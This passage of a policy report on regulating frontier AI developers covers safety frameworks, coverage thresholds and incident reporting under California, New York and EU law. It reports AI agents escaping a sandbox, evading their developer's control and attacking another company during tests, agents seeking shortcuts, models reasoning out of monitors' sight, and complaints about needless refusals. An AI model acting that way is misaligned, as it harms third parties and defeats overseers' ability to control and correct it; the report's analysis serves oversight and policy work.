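Employees' accounts fit this explanation. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

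Axios published a more alarming account on 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future models internal, some wanted to stop training, and others thought the problem could be fixed. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that staff found the models difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

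These sources know far more than outsiders do, but they are anonymous and describe what they fear executives will do, not what executives have done. The report is therefore better evidence that staff see a serious risk than that their companies are underspending on it. Both companies replied that safety could slow their releases. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security, a costly precaution of the kind Example Lab would have skipped.

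Changes to safety teams are also hard to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In February 2026, it dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so an official would need to know what happened to the team's staff, computing budget and unfinished projects.

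Developers' own safety frameworks contain more direct evidence. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic included a similar provision in a footnote to its October 2024 policy, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to press the US government for regulation in that case.

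Each company can defend a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when competitors don't hold back, since holding back alone may hurt it badly and protect nobody. But if every developer adopted one, the least careful could lower the standard for all. Ziosi and colleagues criticise judging a model by the risk it adds to what competitors have already released. Each release can then look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Where a law binds a developer to its own framework, the developer could use such a clause to relax its safeguards and still claim to comply. Companies revise their frameworks often, so officials need the version in force on the day of the decision.

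A developer can lose business by holding to safety limits. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

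Companies also try to influence the rules. Trout cites a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that by August 2026 the company was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, the weaker law that eventually passed. The article dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, but legislators introduced that bill in 2025.

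OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. It had already adopted much of this after the Hugging Face incident, so the amendment would add little to its own costs while making its rivals spend more. That commercial motive doesn't make the proposal bad. Example Lab could sensibly support a law that forced every developer to test for a month, because it would lose fewer customers if its rivals had to wait too. Officials should focus more on what such a proposal leaves out. OpenAI defined the incidents to watch for as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches what happened in July, but would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring.

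A private agreement to slow down could also reduce the cost of delay, but it may be illegal. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They also argued, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

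The plaintiffs reasonably worry that rivals who agree to hold back products can use safety as a pretext, and that customers cannot check. But they also argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility, whereas in the Example Lab calculation a company acting alone skips a test worth $250 million to society. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law requiring the same delay of every company would therefore achieve much of what Amodei wanted without the conduct they complain about. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to permit safety discussions. Until a court or the government settles the matter, companies have both a legal reason and a convenient excuse not to coordinate.

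### Pressures towards more care

Developers do sometimes delay products for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Hugging Face incident had happened weeks earlier, so another accident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI's reputation. The delay seems to have lasted only weeks. By 1 September OpenAI was planning a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

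Reputation alone would make Example Lab test only if the company expected an accident to cost it a further $48 billion in lost business, more than a year's revenue. A loss that large is possible after a disaster that everyone traces to one company, but much less likely when the cause is disputed or the public blames AI companies in general.

Customers demand reliable products, and developers respond, but the demand is weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face. Customers can also push for fewer safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Some of those refusals were probably needless. But customers have a reason to complain about any refusal they meet, while the people it protects may never know about it.

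Voluntary disclosure gives outsiders information they could not otherwise get. In August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report revealing that it was using Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Altman has promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. If developers keep these promises, misconduct will be easier to discover and penalties more likely. Yet a developer that discloses a failure also helps people who want to sue it, which gives less candid developers an advantage. Developers also tend to disclose least about the things that are useful to know. Ziosi and colleagues cite a study of published model documentation in which the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those developers most often left empty.

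Some companies have changed who makes the decisions. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic had arranged to give control of its board to experts with a limited financial interest in its success. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the group, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company owned by the seven founders controls most other votes. The trust has no end date, but its powers can change by amendment.

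In principle, a structure like this could correct more than any of the other counterweights. Directors who gave full weight to harm outside the company would count the $600 million and order the test. But they would depend on managers to tell them that the question existed, and they would need investors and staff to accept the loss. In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, but it could not keep the company together without him. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he then returned.

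In August, OpenAI slowed a release, while Anthropic, with its trust in place, concluded that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. This is a small test of whether a company's structure predicts its conduct. The two companies were judging different models, so the comparison does not show that the trust failed. It does mean that an official should check whether the trustees have ever changed a specific decision.

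### Telling ignorance from neglect

A developer that lacks a safeguard will often say that nobody knows how to build it, and sometimes that is true. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by cause. To help test the developer's claim, an official can ask which of these causes explains the missing safeguard, and then what the developer did about it.

When a problem comes from poor implementation, the developer should have to explain itself. Ziosi and colleagues put several problems in this category, including weak internal rules for deciding when staff may use a new model and inconsistent standards for how much risk is acceptable. Another simple example is missing safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to allow for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail, but developers' own frameworks often leave out these margins, even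 though adding them requires no scientific discovery. The official should ask for the record of who considered the measure, what they thought it would cost, and why they decided against it. If the company would have borne most of the cost while others got most of the benefit, neglect is the most likely explanation.

When science can't yet provide a reliable safeguard, the question is whether the developer acted with that limit in mind. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, works in most situations, but determined users can bring the knowledge back with further training or carefully chosen prompts. No durable version is currently available, so a developer isn't negligent for lacking one, but it would be negligent to release a dangerous model with unlearning as its only protection.

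The remaining problems arise because established methods of risk management do not fit frontier AI well. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers lack the accident data for such a figure, so they usually set thresholds for what a model can do. The lack of data justifies a different measure, but it does not justify letting the developer choose its own limit, which in aviation is the regulator's job. An official should ask whether the developer tried the established method, and exactly which part of it failed.

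Most real failures involve both ignorance and neglect. When OpenAI's agents learnt to look for shortcuts, researchers had no reliable way to predict how far the behaviour would spread. But OpenAI also neglected to run the tests with the monitors it already used on most of its coding agents. If a company has solved the same problem where it mattered more to the business, a lack of scientific knowledge was not what stopped it elsewhere.

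This check works better for judging one company than the whole industry. Each developer gains by leaving exploratory safety research to the others, and if they all do so, the research doesn't get done and each can truthfully say that no method exists. Officials should therefore also ask how much money, staff and computing time the developer has put into finding a method, and compare that with what it has put into making the model more capable.

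## Deciding whom to regulate and how to write the duties

An official can question a developer about a missing safeguard only if the law covers that developer and requires something of it. When drafting the law, legislators choose a trigger, the fact that brings a company under the law, and decide how precisely to describe what the company must do. A badly chosen trigger leaves dangerous work outside the law, and even a covered company can comply without becoming any safer if its duties are badly written.

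### Models, uses or companies

Most frontier statutes use a compute threshold, so whether they apply depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The best argument for this is that a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so it knows roughly how much computation it will use before anyone can test what the model can do. Officials can tell whether the law applies without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. The burden also falls on the few companies that train such models rather than the many businesses that use them.

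Others would rather regulate what people do with AI. They argue that a developer that trains and studies a model has not yet harmed anyone, and that researchers could experiment without licences or technical standards if the law covered only harmful uses. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, propose that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the paper, invests in AI companies. The argument for regulating use is strongest where the danger depends on where a model is used. When a bank uses a model that refuses loans unfairly, for example, the bank knows its customers and the lending laws, and the developer may know neither.

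In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws can burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers and distributors of AI systems, and companies using them that were too large to count as small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, so a covered employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. Customers who face that paperwork may buy less AI, so the rules can also cost developers sales. Better drafting could avoid much of this. Colorado's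 AI Act of 2024 is also use-based, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as limited to consequential decisions in fields such as employment, housing and credit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to resolve through drafting. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't easily detect or correct the fault, and they may be the people it deceives. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and no customer ever had access to the main model. A law on uses could have covered the attack only by treating OpenAI's own test as a regulated use, and it would then no longer leave research unregulated.

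They propose that the trigger for regulation be the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. American law regulates medicines product by product, since a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Frontier developers, they argue, are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish a committee that guarded against such thefts, and neither failure is a property of a model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for instance if a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons can consult a weaker model that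 has it.

Basing coverage on the company rather than the model also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires disclosures for each new model has to specify which changes create one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using, and separately on any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

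If companies split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold, the attempt would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and banking regulators and courts already look through such arrangements. The more serious objection is that the threshold misses a smaller company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer for that case. That may happen soon if OpenAI is right that open-source models will catch up with its July agents.

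### What the thresholds catch and miss

The three state laws use a computation threshold to determine which developers they cover and a revenue threshold to determine which of those bear the heaviest duties. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California counts the previous year's revenue and includes affiliates. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, reports that New York's legislature adopted the same two thresholds when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026.

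| Trigger | Computation | Company test | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Capable models trained with less; low-revenue developers need no safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | As in California, plus models with no link to New York |
| Illinois | Same | Same | As in California, and most duties start only in 2028 |
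| EU AI Act | 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Most models below the line, unless the Commission designates them |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI development | Dangerous models that cost little to develop |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the EU's stricter duties, which include evaluations and incident reports, but to none of the duties in the three states. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. The spending test would cover a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing. In California, that laboratory would become a frontier developer as soon as it began a large enough training run. It would then have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

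The computation threshold misses gains in ability that don't require a larger training run. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in the same subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models of this kind also do better when given more time to think, which uses extra computation that isn't part of training. Developers can make a model more capable still by connecting it to software tools or running many copies at once. OpenAI's agents pooled their work before the Hugging Face attack, and a threshold for training one model doesn't account for how many copies work together.

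Even the training total is open to argument, and developers will prefer whichever interpretation keeps them outside the law. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text, then devotes a fifth of the final total to reinforcement learning. The model is below the 10^26 threshold if the law counts only the first stage, but above it, at about 1.06 × 10^26, if the law counts both. SB 53 counts both, but similar questions arise about computation spent on a failed run, on generating artificial training data, or on a model that keeps learning after release. A harder case is a covered model that discovers how to train its successor with less computation, so that the successor falls below the threshold.

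Over time the threshold will also cover too many models. Only a few exceed 10^26 today, but analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Agencies with few technical staff could then spend their time on models that are no longer unusual.

A law that covered any model with a dangerous capability, instead of using these proxies, would discourage developers from looking for such capabilities, because only those that looked and found one would have duties. A better approach is to cover any company that meets either the computation test or the spending test, and to apply the duties to everything that company does with its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations, although they prefer a trigger based on the company alone.

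### Models that never leave the company

A law may clearly cover a company but barely apply to some of its models. Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps related to internal deployment.

One gap is unclear scope, especially for models used inside the company that developed them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on the model begins with its release. Both acts also require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could let hundreds of engineers use a model every day and argue that this was only a trial. The federal proposal's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only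 once the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use it internally for years without breaking the ban. EU law covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not extend to AI that speeds up a company's commercial development, but nobody has yet tested the point.

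The laws also leave a gap by fixing compliance at one moment. A released model has versions and a launch date, but an internal one can change every day. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then trains it further on company code and connects it to more tools. By March it may be able to do far more, although no single change looked important. The state laws let each developer write its own criteria for which changes require disclosure. The EU's code of practice is more specific, listing new tools and extra thinking time among the changes that should prompt an update, but the company still judges whether a change is material. Drafters could narrow this gap by requiring developers to measure change from the last full assessment instead of from the previous adjustment. That would not solve the problem of models that drift from experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy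 them.

The remaining gap is that companies know more about their models than officials do. Officials may need facts about a model's training and use to show that the law applies, but be unable to demand those facts until they have shown it. New York's RAISE Act partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register with the state's financial services department every two years. California has no such register. Registration identifies the companies but not their internal models, and in the EU developers owe detailed reports on a model only when they put it on the market. A law that covers whole companies has a clear advantage here, because officials can ask for a list of every model a company uses without first proving that any of them qualifies.

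### Rules, principles and frameworks

After deciding which developers to regulate, legislators have to decide how specific the duties should be. A rule prescribes an action, such as running a named test before release. A principle states an aim, such as keeping models safe and secure, and leaves the method to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Rules make it clear what developers must do and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit cases where nobody yet knows the best method, but they leave developers less sure what to do and cost more to enforce.

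Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Over time, rules should replace many of the principles. They base this on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing
- many safety practices are immature
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
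- developers' incentives conflict with the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's methods better than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires

Close oversight is essential to the proposal because of its assumptions about incentives and expertise. A developer that gains from spending less will use the freedom a broad principle gives it to do so, and a regulator with little information will not notice. Some of the assumptions have weakened since 2024. OpenAI now monitors every test in which its strongest models use tools, so at least that practice is mature enough to become a rule.

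SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act rely on a third form of duty, in which the developer writes its own safety framework and the law requires the developer to follow it. The framework must cover a list of subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, security for unreleased models, and risks from internal use, but the developer fills in the content. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on this approach among American states and other governments, including in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

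This form uses the company's own knowledge. Its engineers know which tests the next model might fail and which safeguards they can run, and officials would have to copy those details from the company to write them into a statute. Once the developer publishes a specific promise, officials can enforce it almost as they would a rule. Developers can also try different methods, which officials can then compare. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

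California chose this form after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 contained requirements that SB 53 does not, such as safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. After the veto, the governor commissioned a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the new approach its motto, "trust but verify".

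*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It begins with an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A law that produces evidence eases the dilemma because later legislators can decide with better information. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The report leaves several choices to California, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

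The report's contributors have close ties to the approach they describe. Singer also worked on the earlier California report, another contributor now works at Anthropic, and a third has joined the state office that receives developers' reports. The report is therefore a better guide to carrying out the approach than to deciding whether to adopt it. Its writers acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for testing models and assessing companies. Kwon and Casper find, more bluntly, that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides an independent way to check what developers submit. Illinois will add audits in 2028, but until then much of the checking depends on outsiders who compare a company's published promises with its published conduct.

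### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One of those outsiders, a non-profit called the Midas Project, made such a comparison five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but took the precaution because it could not rule it out.

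According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

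Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It applied safeguards against high cyber risk because it could not rule that risk out, but when it could not measure autonomy directly, it accepted the indirect evidence and left out the other safeguards. That may have been reasonable if the indirect evidence was strong, but the company made the judgement alone, and a different answer would have required it to do more. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

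In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the state laws. It promised to assess each new model for four risks and give each risk a tier from one to three. The risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

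The September complaint is stronger than the February one because checking whether a report contains a tier doesn't require measuring autonomy. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the outcome could depend on exactly what it promised to publish. California did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on much older and broader law.

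A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. If Example Lab promises in its framework to test for a month before each release, skipping the test breaks the law. If it promises only "appropriate testing", it can skip the test, save $350 million and argue that it complied. To reduce this advantage, a statute could require courts to interpret an unclear framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. It could also hold a developer to the framework published before the release, so that a clarification published on launch day would count only for the next model. If a company publishes two frameworks, the statute should either make both binding or require the company to choose one in advance.

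### Keeping the duties current

With time horizons growing about tenfold a year, a threshold or a list of tests can become outdated before officials first enforce it. Legislators can let an agency change the details. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general power to make rules, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version replaced that power with recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. In New York, a new office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold. This power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object.

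Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that delegation matters most at the federal level. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend its own law, while Congress can take years to pass even a change that most members support. The advocacy group wants a federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers and which incidents developers must report. To limit lobbying, the agency's power should be narrow. For example, the law might let it move the computation threshold only within set limits and require it to publish its reasons each time.

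Yearly review is a weaker tool because a recommendation changes nothing until the legislature acts on it. The Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's main definitions every year, and New York's office must start reporting in January 2028, a year after its act takes effect. Review would be stronger if recommendations took effect automatically unless legislators voted them down within, say, 90 days.

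An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to return to a law, which lapses unless they renew it. It also helps opponents of the law, who can win by delaying. Several American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. For frontier AI, it would be safer to let only the technical figures expire and keep the duties permanent. The figure that replaces an expired one should be stricter. If a threshold of 10^26 operations reverted to 10^25 after two years, developers would have a reason to want the review.

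### One duty in three forms

The July incident suggests that developers should have a duty to watch their models during tests, which most readers would think sensible. The versions of this duty below use invented wording, and each covers training, testing and internal use to avoid the gaps that Kwon and Casper found.

| Form | Possible wording | How it would have applied in July 2026 | How a careless developer could comply |
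|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A developer shall run automated monitoring whenever a model uses software tools, and shall pause the activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless staff show that the alert is false. | OpenAI would have broken it by starting the tests without monitors, before any harm occurred. | Run a cheap monitor that rarely raises a severe alert. |
| Principle | A developer shall keep its models under effective control at all times. | OpenAI could have argued until the break-in that its isolated computers were effective control. | Adopt any plausible precaution and defend it if something goes wrong. |
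| Framework | A developer shall publish how it monitors its models, which alerts stop an activity and who may stop it, and shall do as it has published. If the text has two reasonable meanings, the safer one applies. | A framework that left out tests would have been a breach visible to anyone who read it. | Promise very little, in clear language. |

The rule would have been the easiest to enforce in July, but it would work only while monitors can detect what matters, and models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The principle would cover failures its drafters had not imagined, but officials would usually have to prove a breach after the damage was done. The framework would produce the most useful detail if something stopped the developer from promising too little.

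A statute can use the rule as that minimum. It would require every covered developer to run monitors and give someone the authority to stop the test, since leading companies can already do both. The framework would then define what behaviour counts as a severe alert for that company's models. An agency could reject a definition that would have missed the known incidents, starting with the one involving OpenAI's message boards.

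## Getting information out of the developer

A duty to monitor tests does little good if officials can't find out whether the monitors were running. Officials can read what a developer publishes, receive its reports of incidents, demand answers to specific questions, and listen to its employees. It makes sense to start with published documents, because they take very little effort to read and help officials decide what to ask about later.

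### Published frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for all its models and a transparency report for each model it releases or substantially modifies. Under the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the basic transparency report need only give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to make contact. Only developers above the revenue threshold must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

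Officials will get the most from these documents by treating them as statements to check later. The act bars any developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and bars a large developer from misleading anyone about whether it follows its own framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. After an incident, an official can check whether the framework's account of the company's monitoring was true when it was written.

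A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Officials should read these justifications closely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

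Published documents reveal more about a developer's plans than about its conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described formal incident response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. On 27 June 2026, its on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The institute found no information about any system at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. Developers publish transparency reports only when they release a model, so the reports don't cover the internal models that worry Kwon and Casper.

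Redactions are one sign that this channel is failing. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A company's claim of secrecy is weak if its competitors publish the figure it hides. Officials should also be suspicious when a report on a much stronger model repeats the wording of the previous one, or when a result that the framework promises is missing, as the Midas Project alleged about OpenAI's risk tiers.

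### Incident reports

Incident reports cover events that a company might never choose to disclose. Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should pass safety-critical information to governments and other developers, who would decide how to respond. Under their proposal, independent experts in universities and civil society would also receive the key facts.

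California's system shares companies' reports with governments but not with other developers. Companies report through a confidential online portal to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and even the versions that lawmakers see may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary that names no companies. There are so few large developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful might still identify a company.

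Developers can learn from each other's incidents. At a hearing in the California Assembly on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that OpenAI's disclosure had led her company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three cases in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. The company running the tests for Anthropic had left an internet connection open, although Claude's instructions said that it had none. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require them to.

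If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Anthropic might not have looked. Full reports may describe unfixed security holes, which is a good reason not to circulate them. But the state could send other developers a short warning without the company's name or the technical details.

The three main sets of rules give developers very different amounts of time.

| Rule | Time to report | What starts the clock |
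|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice, depending on the harm | Learning that the company's model was involved |

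Both states also give a developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, it must also report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours, according to Mondaq. The EU duty applies to providers of models with systemic risk, according to Nemko Digital, an AI compliance adviser.

The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. In California, a developer could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers decided that the event met the definition. The text published by the New York State Senate leaves less room for that argument, because the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns the relevant facts. California's reporting form also makes lateness hard to spot. The act requires the form to include the date of the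 incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, but not the date of discovery, which determines whether the report is on time.

Under SB 53, large developers send the emergency office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models. These are the only regular reports the state receives about models the public has never seen. A developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Developers must summarise "any assessment", so one that assessed little would have little to send. The office sees the developer's conclusions but not the tests behind them. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, so the state might have first learned of all three from a single quarterly summary.

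A useful summary would list every model in internal use, each one's tools and permissions, and what has changed since the last summary. An official should worry if several summaries in a row repeat the same conclusion word for word while the company's published research describes rapid progress. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, the emergency office's deputy director for homeland security, replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not give a number. She had already said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

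### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

Snow told the hearing that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold. The act defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its numerical settings), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
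| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, both of which are on the act's list of dangerous conduct. But a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
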